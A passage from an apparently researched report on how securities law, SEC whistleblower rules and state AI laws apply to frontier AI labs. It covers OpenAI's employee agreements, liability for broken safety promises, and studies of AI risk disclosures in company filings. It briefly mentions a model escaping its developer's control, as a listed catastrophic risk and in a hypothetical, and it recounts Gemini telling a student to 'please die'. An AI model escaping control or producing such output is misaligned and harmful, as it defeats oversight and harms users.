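The letter's argument is mostly about safety. It cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told agencies to use existing laws against the technology's dangers, and argues that employees are best placed to detect those dangers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That weakened the letter's case for urgency but did not affect Rule 21F-17, which does not depend on the order.

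### Questions from Congress

Grassley, an Iowa Republican, has campaigned against restrictive nondisclosure agreements for more than a decade. On August 1, 2024, he wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and requested copies of the new versions (Grassley, 2024). He asked how many employees had sought permission since the start of 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed each time. He also asked about every SEC investigation of the company in that period, and set a deadline of August 15.

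The request about permissions was the most useful of these for testing the complaint. Records of employees asking the company whether they could talk to the government, particularly if it had refused any of them, would have shown that the alleged consent requirement operated in practice. Grassley's staff had already asked for OpenAI's employment agreements in two conversations in July, but his spokesperson said the company had not yet provided them, according to Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

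OpenAI had begun to respond before Grassley wrote. In July a spokesperson told the Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, according to a statement reproduced in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Five other senators had asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, according to the *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Brian Schatz's office. Kwon replied on July 31 that the company would not enforce them, with some exceptions, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

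After Grassley's letter, Altman posted that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. He said the company had never used those provisions. A spokesperson added that company policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. Neither statement addressed whether the old contracts had required employees to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, or to waive whistleblower awards. Dropping a non-disparagement clause would not fix either problem.

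A week later, Warren and Trahan (2024), Democrats in the Senate and House, asked which document governs if OpenAI's employee handbook conflicts with an employee's contract. Kwon had told the senators that the handbook now allowed reports to any government agency. This defense was weak because an employee deciding whether to call the SEC has little reason to rely on a handbook the company can rewrite when a signed contract puts millions of dollars at risk.

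### Testing the alleged terms against the rule

The exhibits to the complaint are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the exact wording the whistleblowers rely on. If the letter describes the contracts correctly, the SEC's earlier orders still give a fair idea of how it would treat each term.

Reporting that a company deceived its investors necessarily disparages it, so a non-disparagement clause without an exception for the SEC covers such a report. At OpenAI, a person who broke the clause could have lost all their equity, which is a serious obstacle on any ordinary reading of "impede". Piper confirmed the lifelong clause and the threats to equity, but did not report whether the same contracts also allowed reports to the government. If they did, OpenAI would have a good answer to this allegation.

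The consent requirement would be the clearest violation, because it closely resembles what KBR did. An employee who has to ask the company for permission to report it gives up anonymity and warns the company of a possible investigation. But Piper's articles do not describe such a term, so the allegation depends on the letter and its unpublished exhibits.

Award waivers fit the wording of the rule less well, because a person who has signed one can still contact the SEC. The SEC has nevertheless punished companies for them repeatedly. In September 2024 it charged seven companies over such waivers, even though their agreements expressly said that people could file charges with government agencies, according to Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies*. All seven settled. A company that fought the charge could argue, with some force, that removing a reward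 for speaking is not the same as impeding speech.

Piper's reporting partly supports the secrecy allegation, since her first article said former employees could not even acknowledge the agreement. Unless the agreement made an exception, an employee could not show it to the SEC, even though the agreement itself might have broken the law.

If OpenAI violated the rule, correcting its contracts would not undo the violation. KBR amended its confidentiality statement and still paid a penalty. OpenAI has not publicly admitted a violation, and neither the SEC nor a court has publicly found one. Kohn's firm calls the agreements illegal, but it is the complainants' advocate. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, the firm also represented the whistleblower in the KBR case, so it knows the rule well and has an interest in a broad reading of it.

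### No public outcome

As of early December 2026, the SEC appears not to have published any charge, settlement or closing statement about OpenAI's employee agreements. OpenAI was not among the seven companies that settled with the SEC in September 2024. The first order of this kind under Atkins came in May 2026, against the shoe retailer Foot Locker. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) describes it as the first such settlement since January 2025, which rules out a settlement with OpenAI between those dates.

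The SEC usually does not announce when it opens or drops an investigation. The staff may have decided that OpenAI had fixed the problem, may still be working on the case, or may never have taken it up. The agency generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could still seek one until 2029 over agreements that OpenAI used in spring 2024. The SEC's reported inquiry into what OpenAI told its investors is a separate matter.

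OpenAI changed its contracts, but the SEC deserves little of the credit. Six days after Piper's first article, and more than five weeks before the date of the letter to Gensler, the company promised to drop the non-disparagement terms. It sent employees another notice and updated its documents in July. By then it was under pressure from the complaint, the press and several senators, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

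### How large the penalties are

The SEC's settlements with other companies give some idea of what OpenAI might have had to pay.

| Company | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| KBR (2015) | Threatened witnesses with dismissal if they discussed internal investigations without approval from company lawyers | $130,000 |
| Monolith Resources (2023), a private company | Had 22 former employees waive awards | $225,000 |
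| Seven companies (September 2024) | Used award waivers; two also had restrictive confidentiality clauses | Over $3 million together |
| Foot Locker (May 2026) | Had about 148 departing employees waive awards | $148,000 |

The Foot Locker case resembles the allegation about OpenAI's award waivers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), executives and employees in departments such as finance and legal had to sign such a waiver to receive severance pay. Under the contract, they could take part in SEC investigations but were "waiving the right to receive any award". The SEC knew of no one the clause had deterred and of no attempt to enforce it. Foot Locker had started removing the waivers before the SEC contacted it but missed some templates.

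The penalty works out at $1,000 per agreement, which Debevoise thinks could become a benchmark. The SEC had imposed much higher penalties before, including about $10,000 per agreement for Monolith. The clothing company a.k.a. Brands, one of the seven, paid $399,750, according to ABC News' *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules*. National Law Review counts five agreements in that case, which makes the penalty about $80,000 per agreement.

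If the SEC had found a hypothetical 1,000 unlawful agreements at OpenAI, the company would have paid $1 million at Foot Locker's rate per agreement, about $10 million at Monolith's, and about $80 million at a.k.a. Brands'. Piper put OpenAI's valuation at about $80 billion in May 2024, so the largest of these penalties would have been 0.1 percent of the company's value. For a lab worth $900 billion, the same penalty would be less than 0.01 percent.

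As of September 2024, the record penalty was the $18 million that J.P. Morgan paid that January over confidentiality agreements with clients. A frontier lab could pay that too without changing its plans, but a single employee leaving OpenAI could have lost more by speaking out than Foot Locker paid for all 148 agreements.

An SEC order can be useful even if the fine is trivial. KBR agreed in its settlement to try to contact employees who had signed its confidentiality statement, and Monolith told its former employees that they could still collect whistleblower awards. A similar notice from OpenAI would probably do more for safety than the fine, because people who believe an old threat still binds them would learn that they are free to talk to the SEC.

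### Dangers that break no securities law

Suppose an engineer at a lab finds that its new model gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The lab has said nothing to investors about the subject, and releasing the model would break no securities law. Rule 21F-17 covers only reports of possible securities violations, so a contract that bars the engineer from reporting this danger may not violate the rule.

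Kohn nevertheless advised people with AI safety concerns to file a confidential complaint with the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. He considered this the safest method, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). His advice works best if the person complaining can describe the danger as a deception of investors.

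For example, the lab might tell funds investing in a $10 billion round that it never releases a model before finishing its tests for biological risks, when the engineer knows that it released the last model with half of those tests undone. The false statement could violate Rule 10b-5, because an untested risk could lead to lawsuits or a ban on the product. The engineer would report what the lab told the funds, what the test records show and when the sale took place. The SEC's rules require only a reasonable belief that a violation may have occurred, so the engineer does not have to prove that anyone lost money.

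Complaints about safety itself can be harder to present as securities violations. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to meet a May launch date, undermining a pledge it had made to the White House a year earlier. OpenAI denied cutting corners. If the report was right, the company fell short of its pledge, but that alone would not be securities fraud. A whistleblower would also have to show that OpenAI misled investors about its testing, and that an extra week or month of tests would have mattered to them.

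A lab can defeat this approach by being frank with investors. If it tells the funds that its models might help terrorists, it has not deceived them about that danger, so the engineer has no fraud to report. The approach is also weak if the managers honestly think the risk is lower than the engineer does, or if the harm would fall entirely on strangers and cost investors nothing.

A lab could also add a sentence to its contracts allowing employees to report securities violations to the SEC and collect awards, while keeping every other restriction. This would probably comply with Rule 21F-17, but the contract would still bar the engineer with the pathogen result from disclosing it. The rule also does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist or an outside safety researcher.

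### Laws written for AI employees

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* describes a law that would bar AI companies from stopping employees from telling the government about significant risks to public welfare, illegal conduct or broken public commitments. A promise to the White House would count as a public commitment, so nobody would need to find an investor who had relied on it.

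California adopted some of this in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and also requires large labs to publish safety information. Frontier developers may not use contracts or policies to prevent certain employees from reporting violations of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". They also may not retaliate against those employees for reporting. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act.

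A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act lists the qualifying kinds of incident, including help with making a biological weapon and a model's escape from its developer's control. An engineer whose job was to assess such risks could therefore probably report the pathogen result without mentioning investors.

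California's act leaves out many of the people who might notice a danger, because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson or contractor who came across a worrying test result would have to rely on more general laws. If criminals used a model to steal $100 million from pensioners, the loss would fall below the act's damage threshold. California also pays whistleblowers no awards, so an employee who expects reporting to end their career gets legal protection but no compensation for the risk. The December 2025 presidential order against state AI laws also makes the act's future less certain.

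OpenAI's own policy now goes further than SB 53 in some respects. An October 2024 version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), already stated that the company did not prohibit reports to government agencies. The revised version of January 12, 2026, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), covers contractors as well as employees. It states that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and do not have to notify OpenAI first, the opposite of the consent requirement the whistleblowers alleged. It names the SEC as one such authority and refers staff to the California attorney general's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues.

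AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the 2024 version of its Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* notes that both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act specifically require protections for whistleblowers. OpenAI dated its revision less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect, which suggests the law had some influence.

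The policy has limits. Current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it published the policy. OpenAI can also revise the policy again, which it could not do with a statute.

Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would prohibit retaliation against current and former AI employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Employees could not sign these rights away. The engineer could be protected even if no investor had been misled and the danger did not threaten more than 50 people.

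Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. In early December 2026, Whistleblower Network News was still asking readers to sign a petition for it. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and Grassley would have to introduce it again.

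## Antifraud law and companies' statements about AI safety

An employee can tell the SEC that a lab has broken a safety promise, but the SEC can punish the lab only if the promise misled investors. A safety promise becomes a securities matter when it is false or misleading, bears on the company's value, and investors rely on it, or on a market price that reflects it, when they trade the company's shares. This can include promises made outside filings and to people other than investors. Many of the disputed statements in a shareholder suit against Facebook are privacy assurances that the company and its executives gave to users, journalists and Congress, according to the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026).

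### What a plaintiff has to prove

Rule 10b-5 bans untrue and misleading statements, schemes to defraud, and any practice that operates as a fraud, according to eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*. Disputes over safety promises mostly concern Rule 10b-5(b), which covers statements.

Under the Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, an investor must allege that the company made a material misstatement or a misleading omission in connection with a purchase or sale of securities, and did so with intent to deceive or with "deliberate recklessness". The investor must also allege that they relied on the deception and lost money because of it.

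Deliberate recklessness is an extreme departure from ordinary care that presents a danger of misleading investors so obvious that the speaker must have known of it. Investors must present specific facts pointing to this state of mind at the start of the case, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. A court dismisses the suit if an innocent explanation is more convincing.

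The SEC has an easier task because it does not have to prove reliance or loss. It can also use Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, parts of which cover careless deception in the sale of securities. That section covers private companies too.

| What must be shown | Investor under Rule 10b-5(b) | SEC under Rule 10b-5(b) | SEC under Section 17(a)(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material misstatement or half-truth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
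| Intent or recklessness | Yes | Yes | No, carelessness is enough |
| Reliance | Yes | No | No |
| Loss caused by the deception | Yes | No | No |

### Silence and half-truths

Under antifraud law, a lab is much safer saying nothing about a danger than describing it misleadingly. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a type of fuel oil that is typically about 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency decided to cap the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 the company announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and Macquarie's shares fell about 41 percent. Moab, an investor, argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the cap as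 a known uncertainty.

The justices unanimously held that leaving out something Item 303 requires violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if the omission makes one of the company's statements misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Only the second child has told a half-truth, which is literally true but misleading because of what it leaves out.

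In another of the Court's examples, which is closer to AI testing, a seller tells a buyer that two new roads may be built near a property, but not that a third might run through it. A lab could be in the seller's position if it published two reassuring test results and withheld an alarming third, but probably not if it published no results at all.

Companies can still face legal consequences for silence after the ruling, because the SEC can enforce Item 303. People who buy shares in a registered offering can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act if the registration statement omits a required fact, so leaving a danger out of an S-1 is riskier than leaving it out of a later 10-K. The Court did not decide whether the other two parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure silence.

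### Calling a risk hypothetical after it has happened

Companies write most risk factors in terms of what "may" or "could" happen. That wording can become a half-truth once the event has occurred.

In 2014 about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook that also collected information about their friends. The academic behind the quiz passed data on roughly 30 million Americans to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, against Facebook's policies. According to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019), Facebook discovered the misuse in 2015 but kept telling investors for more than two years that users' data "may be improperly accessed, used or disclosed". Facebook settled for $100 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

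The SEC brought the case under the negligence provisions of Section 17(a) and the rules on company reports, not Rule 10b-5. It also alleged that Facebook had no specific procedures for checking its filings against its investigation's findings. This allegation may be more useful for AI safety than the fine, because a lab that has to compare its risk factors with its incidents needs to record the incidents and show them to the people who write its filings. The fine was only about 0.1 percent of the more than $100 billion that Facebook's shares lost in the week after newspapers revealed the scandal in March 2018.

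Shareholders sued separately. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, revived much of their case. It ruled that Facebook could have misled investors by describing data misuse as purely hypothetical "when that exact risk had already transpired". The shareholders did not have to show that Facebook knew its business had already suffered.

The judges relied on their earlier decision about Alphabet, whose staff discovered a bug that had exposed users' data for three years. Before the public learned of the bug, Alphabet repeated its old warnings in quarterly reports and said its risk factors had not materially changed. By the same reasoning, a lab whose model has already escaped its controls during internal use should not tell investors only that a model "could" do so. Anthropic's prospectus describes some past incidents, which is the kind of disclosure this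 rule encourages.

However, a claim can succeed only if the warning relates to the event. The Ninth Circuit rejected claims based on Facebook's warnings about security breaches and losing the public's trust, because those statements did not relate to Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data. A lab that warned only of "unforeseen harms from AI" might therefore avoid liability after almost any particular incident.

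The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which supported Facebook in the case, argues that the rule is mistaken because risk factors are warnings about the future and reasonable investors do not read them as statements about the past. But the Justice Department argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that a warning can falsely imply that the event has not yet happened. The Foundation's argument is reasonable for generic warnings but much weaker when a company knows that the event it describes as a possibility has already occurred.

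The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* but dismissed it on November 22, 2024, without deciding it. The lower court's ruling therefore stands in California, where several frontier labs are based, but does not bind appeals courts elsewhere.

In February 2026 the trial judge, in the Northern District of California, let the claims about Facebook's risk factors proceed. Facebook had argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through risk factors buried in a long filing drafted by lawyers. The judge answered that the whole purpose of such filings is to inform the market. Investors had first sued in March 2018, so almost eight years later the court was still deciding which claims could go forward, and no court had found that Facebook committed fraud.

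### A skipped test

Suppose a publicly traded lab writes in its February annual report, "We test every model for biological risks before release." The statement is true at the time. In May the lab releases a new model without running the test because a competitor is about to launch a product. It repeats the sentence in its August quarterly report. In October a newspaper reveals that the lab skipped the test, and the lab's shares fall from $200 to $180.

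The August statement is the clearest misstatement because it contradicts what the lab knew at the time. Someone who bought 1,000 shares at $200 in September has lost $20,000. Under *Basic*, that investor probably doesn't need to have read the report, because relying on the market price is enough. Someone who bought in March has a poor case, since the lab had not yet broken its promise. Someone injured by the model cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 unless they bought or sold shares.

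The September buyer must still show that the deception caused the loss. This would be difficult if the lab had announced disappointing sales on the same day. If the shares had not fallen, the buyer would have no loss to recover, but the SEC could still bring a case.

The buyer must also show what the lab's executives knew. In the Facebook case, a spokesperson told a journalist in 2017 that the company's investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing. Shareholders lost their claim over this statement because they showed only that the spokesperson should have known it was misleading. An email from the safety team telling the chief executive about the skipped test would show that the chief executive knew. If nobody told the executives who approved the August report, the buyer might lose, though the SEC could still argue that the executives had been careless.

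The lab's defenses would depend largely on its wording. Courts treat vague praise as "puffery" that reasonable investors do not rely on, so "we take safety seriously" would probably not make the lab liable. But anyone with the lab's records could check a claim that it tested "every model" before release.

*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes how investors in General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise, tested this distinction in court. Cruise's executives had called its cars "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan held that the investors could sue over "Level 4", because an engineering standard defines the term, but not over "fully driverless", which meant only that no safety driver sat in the car.

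The lab would have a better defense if it had written, "We believe our models are safe to release." In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Investors would probably assume that a lab had run its usual tests before forming such a belief, so this wording might not protect a lab that had skipped one.

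A promise to test future models might qualify for the statutory protection for forward-looking statements, especially if the lab warned clearly about what could prevent the testing. The example sentence describes what the lab already does, so this defense should fail. In the Facebook case, the Ninth Circuit likewise refused to protect warnings about a problem that had allegedly already occurred. Congress limited the protection to reporting companies and excluded statements made in an initial public offering, so a private lab could not use it when selling shares to a venture fund.

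Immateriality is probably the lab's best defense. The lab could argue that the test was one of 50, that its previous models had passed it, and that it ran the test two weeks after release with a reassuring result. The 10 percent fall in the share price would be strong evidence against this argument. But if investors did not react and skipping the test endangered only strangers, the lab might well win, however serious the danger.

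### State laws that make labs speak

*Macquarie* protects companies that stay silent, but two state laws now require large AI developers to make public statements about safety. Investors and the SEC can compare those statements with the developers' actions and other statements.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their work. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses, limitations and risk assessment results. They must report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*.

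New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pao and colleagues explain that the Act will require developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and review it every year. If they materially change the framework, they will have 30 days to publish the change and the reason for it. They will also have to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model.

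The RAISE Act also requires developers to report confidentially to the state. They must submit summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, call the result "dual misrepresentation risk". A developer whose statements conflict could face one case under an AI law and another under securities or consumer protection law. For example, a transparency report might describe an incident-reporting system that covers a single family of models. If the chief executive then told investors that the system covered everything customers built on the company's models, those investors could use the report as evidence that the statement was false.

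The Cruise case shows how a report to a regulator can become evidence for investors. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although state and federal rules required it to tell regulators what had happened. The full account became public only after California suspended Cruise's permit. The court compared the regulatory record with the public statements and found that they differed enough for investors to allege that the statements were false and that the company had the required state of mind.

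A new Connecticut law could make it easier to show what a lab's leaders knew. It requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymized internal reports about catastrophic risk. If the law applied to the lab in the example, and a safety researcher had reported the skipped test, the directors would find it hard to claim they hadn't been told.

Securities law could also make a broken promise much more expensive. The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can enforce the act. If investors had bought 100 million of the lab's shares at a price inflated by $20, their losses would come to $2 billion, or 2,000 times that penalty. Investors usually settle for much less than their full losses, but even a small fraction could matter to a lab. The money would go to those investors, though, and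 not to anyone the model had harmed. (Cruise's injured pedestrian would likewise receive nothing from the shareholders' suit.)

### The advantage of promising less

A lab can reduce its legal risk by keeping its promises or by making weaker ones. Pao and colleagues advise companies to document the facts behind each claim before making it, which should make their statements more accurate. They also recommend reviewing statements to investors for words such as "all", "every" and "fully". They say plain, nontechnical language is safer because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition.

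This advice is sensible for a client, but it could make public statements about safety less useful. The lab in the example could change "We test every model for biological risks before release" to "We take a responsible approach to biological risk". That would be almost impossible to disprove, and the lab could skip the test without contradicting it. A competitor that never mentioned testing would face even less risk from private lawsuits, so antifraud law can punish the lab that made the firmest commitment but not a more careless one.

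State laws limit this retreat by requiring developers to publish something. But Stanford Law School points out that SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment, require particular tests or forbid the release of a model that fails them. A lab could therefore comply by publishing a modest framework that it can easily follow. Under the RAISE Act, a lab that weakened its framework would at least have to publish the change and justify it. Journalists and customers could then criticize the lab for lowering its standards, even if investors had no grounds to sue.

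Large customers may also insist on specific promises before they buy a model, though more often about errors in their own work than about biological weapons.

### The OpenAI inquiry and the SEC's priorities

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors. SEC staff were examining Sam Altman's internal communications. The inquiry followed the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, when the directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

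There is little evidence that the SEC's inquiry concerned safety promises. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that an outside law firm had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or statements to investors. But OpenAI had commissioned that review, and the firm was examining a different question from the SEC's. As of early December 2026, no charge, settlement or closing statement from the inquiry appears to be public.

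The SEC also does not appear to have brought a case based on a frontier lab's statements about safety. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a review by the law firm where the SEC's current enforcement director was formerly a partner, mentions no such case in the first half of 2026.

Under Atkins, the SEC brings fewer cases and concentrates on traditional fraud. It brought 456 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025, reportedly the fewest in about 20 years. Actions that did not stem from earlier cases or late filings fell by about 30 percent. Gibson Dunn noted no cases about cybersecurity disclosure and controls, which would be the closest precedents for a case about AI incidents. The SEC says its priorities are fraud in selling securities, false accounting and disclosure, insider trading, market manipulation and misconduct by investment advisers.

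A lab that deliberately lied to investors about a safety test would still fit the SEC's enforcement priorities. The SEC has recently pursued misleading statements by large companies, including an agricultural company that paid $40 million after allegedly inflating the performance of an important part of its business. A lab that carelessly left an outdated promise in its filings is less likely to face charges. In March 2026, the acting enforcement director said staff were not looking for companies that make an honest mistake, fix it and help the investors who were harmed.

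The SEC settled the 2019 Facebook case under rules that do not require intent, so the case is an uncertain guide to what the agency would do now. However, Gibson Dunn expected the pace of enforcement to increase in the second half of 2026, after David Woodcock became enforcement director in May and made corporate accounting and disclosure one of his priorities.

The public might also learn less from a settlement than it used to. For more than 50 years, companies that settled with the SEC had to agree not to deny its allegations publicly. The SEC ended that policy in May 2026, so a lab could now pay a penalty over a false safety promise and still insist that the promise was true.

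## What studies of company filings find

Courts and SEC investigators usually examine one company's statements at a time, after something has gone wrong. Researchers have instead read thousands of filings, often using language models for most of the reading, to learn what companies ordinarily tell investors about AI. They find that companies now warn about AI very often, mostly in general terms, and almost never report a particular AI incident.

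### The rise in AI warnings

In 2023, 12 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, named AI as a material risk in their 10-Ks. By August 2025, 72 percent did, according to *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) by the Conference Board, a business research group. CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) puts the 2024 figure at 58 percent and notes that the Conference Board counts robotics and automation as AI. The Conference Board's later *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* puts the share at 83 percent as of December 2025.

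These companies mostly report risks that AI poses to their own business. In 2025 they most often named damage to their reputation (38 percent), for example from a failed AI project or embarrassing chatbot responses, followed by cybersecurity (20 percent). The Conference Board found that companies credited only 2.7 percent of S&P 500 directors with AI expertise.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies using such a term in their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024, though smaller companies mention AI less. Many of the companies that mention AI in their risk factors may hardly use it, since 26 percent of all companies mentioned it there but not in their business description.

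Warnings grew at about the same pace in Britain, where the SEC's rules do not apply but companies must also describe their principal risks. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) covers 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. It was 57.8 percent on the London Stock Exchange's main market, compared with 6.4 percent on AIM, the exchange's lightly regulated market for smaller companies.

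### What the warnings contain

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read the AI passages in 50 companies' filings for 2024. The sample was the ten largest American technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI, and only as a risk. On average, a filing had 11 sentences about legal risks from AI, 8 about competition, 5 about harms that also concern society, and 2 about reputation.

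None of the 50 companies disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon. The sample was small, but it included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which develop some of the most capable models. The large technology companies also tended to blame social risks on other people's misuse of AI and seldom acknowledged that their own systems might contribute.

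Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe much of this text as boilerplate but did not measure how much. Jaworski and Sutton measured this by having a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, grade each passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A boilerplate passage could appear unchanged in almost any company's report. A moderate passage names a particular area of risk, such as new AI regulation, but doesn't explain how it could cause harm or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage explains how the harm could arise and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

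In 2025, 643 British reports mentioned AI risk. Only 67 of these were mainly substantive, equal to 4.3 percent of all reports that year. Of the reports with a warning, 78.5 percent were moderate and about 11 percent were mainly boilerplate. The typical British warning is therefore better than boilerplate, but an investor would still learn little from it. The substantive share of reports with a warning has stayed near 10 percent since 2023, so companies have added many more warnings without making them more specific.

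A substantive passage may not contain much about safety either. In one example from Jaworski and Sutton, a company sets aside £5 million to make three high-risk AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act by a certain date. That disclosure is specific and easy to check, but it doesn't explain what the systems might do to anyone. The grades are also approximate, because the line between moderate and substantive is a matter of judgment.

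Companies may be vague because they have only begun to manage AI risks and lack the information to say more, or because their lawyers advise them that specific statements are easier to sue over. Disclosures may improve with time in the first case, but in the second they will probably stay vague unless a rule requires more detail.

### Comparing warnings with what went wrong

Allmendinger and colleagues compared filings with a separate record of AI incidents to test whether companies had warned about the harms that later occurred, which counting warnings does not show. They assembled 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, using three public databases that depend heavily on news coverage. They identified the companies that had provided or used the AI system in each case, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies registered with the SEC.

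Most of the incidents could not be used. In 6,771 of them, no company that files with the SEC was involved. In another 329, the company had no suitable annual filing before the incident or no periodic filing after it. That left 1,901 incidents.

To compare incidents with filings, the researchers used the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts AI risks into 24 types, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud. A language model assigned one type to each incident. For each passage in the companies' risk factors that mentioned AI, it also recorded which types the passage disclosed, if any. Only about a third of those passages (2,367 of 7,495) disclosed any.

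The researchers then checked whether the company's risk factors had named the incident's type before it happened. They also checked whether the next annual or quarterly filing named it, or whether the company had reported the incident in a Form 8-K or its foreign equivalent. These two yes-or-no checks gave four possible outcomes for each incident.

| | Type disclosed before the incident | Type not disclosed before |
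|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed afterwards** | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

Alphabet had one covered incident and one missed incident in November 2024. A graduate student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for help with questions about ageing, and it told the student to "please die". This incident was covered because Alphabet had warned in its January 2024 10-K that its AI work could create risks of "harmful content", and it repeated the warning in its next 10-K. Independent Turkish news outlets also lost traffic after Google changed its search algorithms, and this incident was missed because neither filing mentioned that type of harm.

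An incident could count as "covered" even if the company's warning was general. The sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" was enough to cover Microsoft's Bing chatbot making things up in long conversations. Alphabet did not have to tell investors what Gemini had said to the student, and in its next 10-K it changed the relevant passage only by adding "violation of rights of publicity" to a list of possible problems. Two language models each classified the company's warning as describing the harm in 89 of 94 covered incidents, but nearly half of those warnings were as general as Microsoft's. Under a stricter comparison, companies would have missed more than half of the incidents.

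### Which harms companies left out

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67 percent of system failures, in which an AI system made an error, worked unreliably or came under attack. They did so for 2 percent of social system harms, a group that covers disinformation and mass surveillance, damage to the public's shared sources of information, and the concentration of power. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for none of the 65 incidents that damaged shared sources of information.

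The difference fits the theory that companies disclose a harm when it could cost them money. Even when companies disclosed system failures, they mostly described themselves as the victim. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the repository's category for AI safety, failures and limitations, the company named only itself as harmed in the matching passages.

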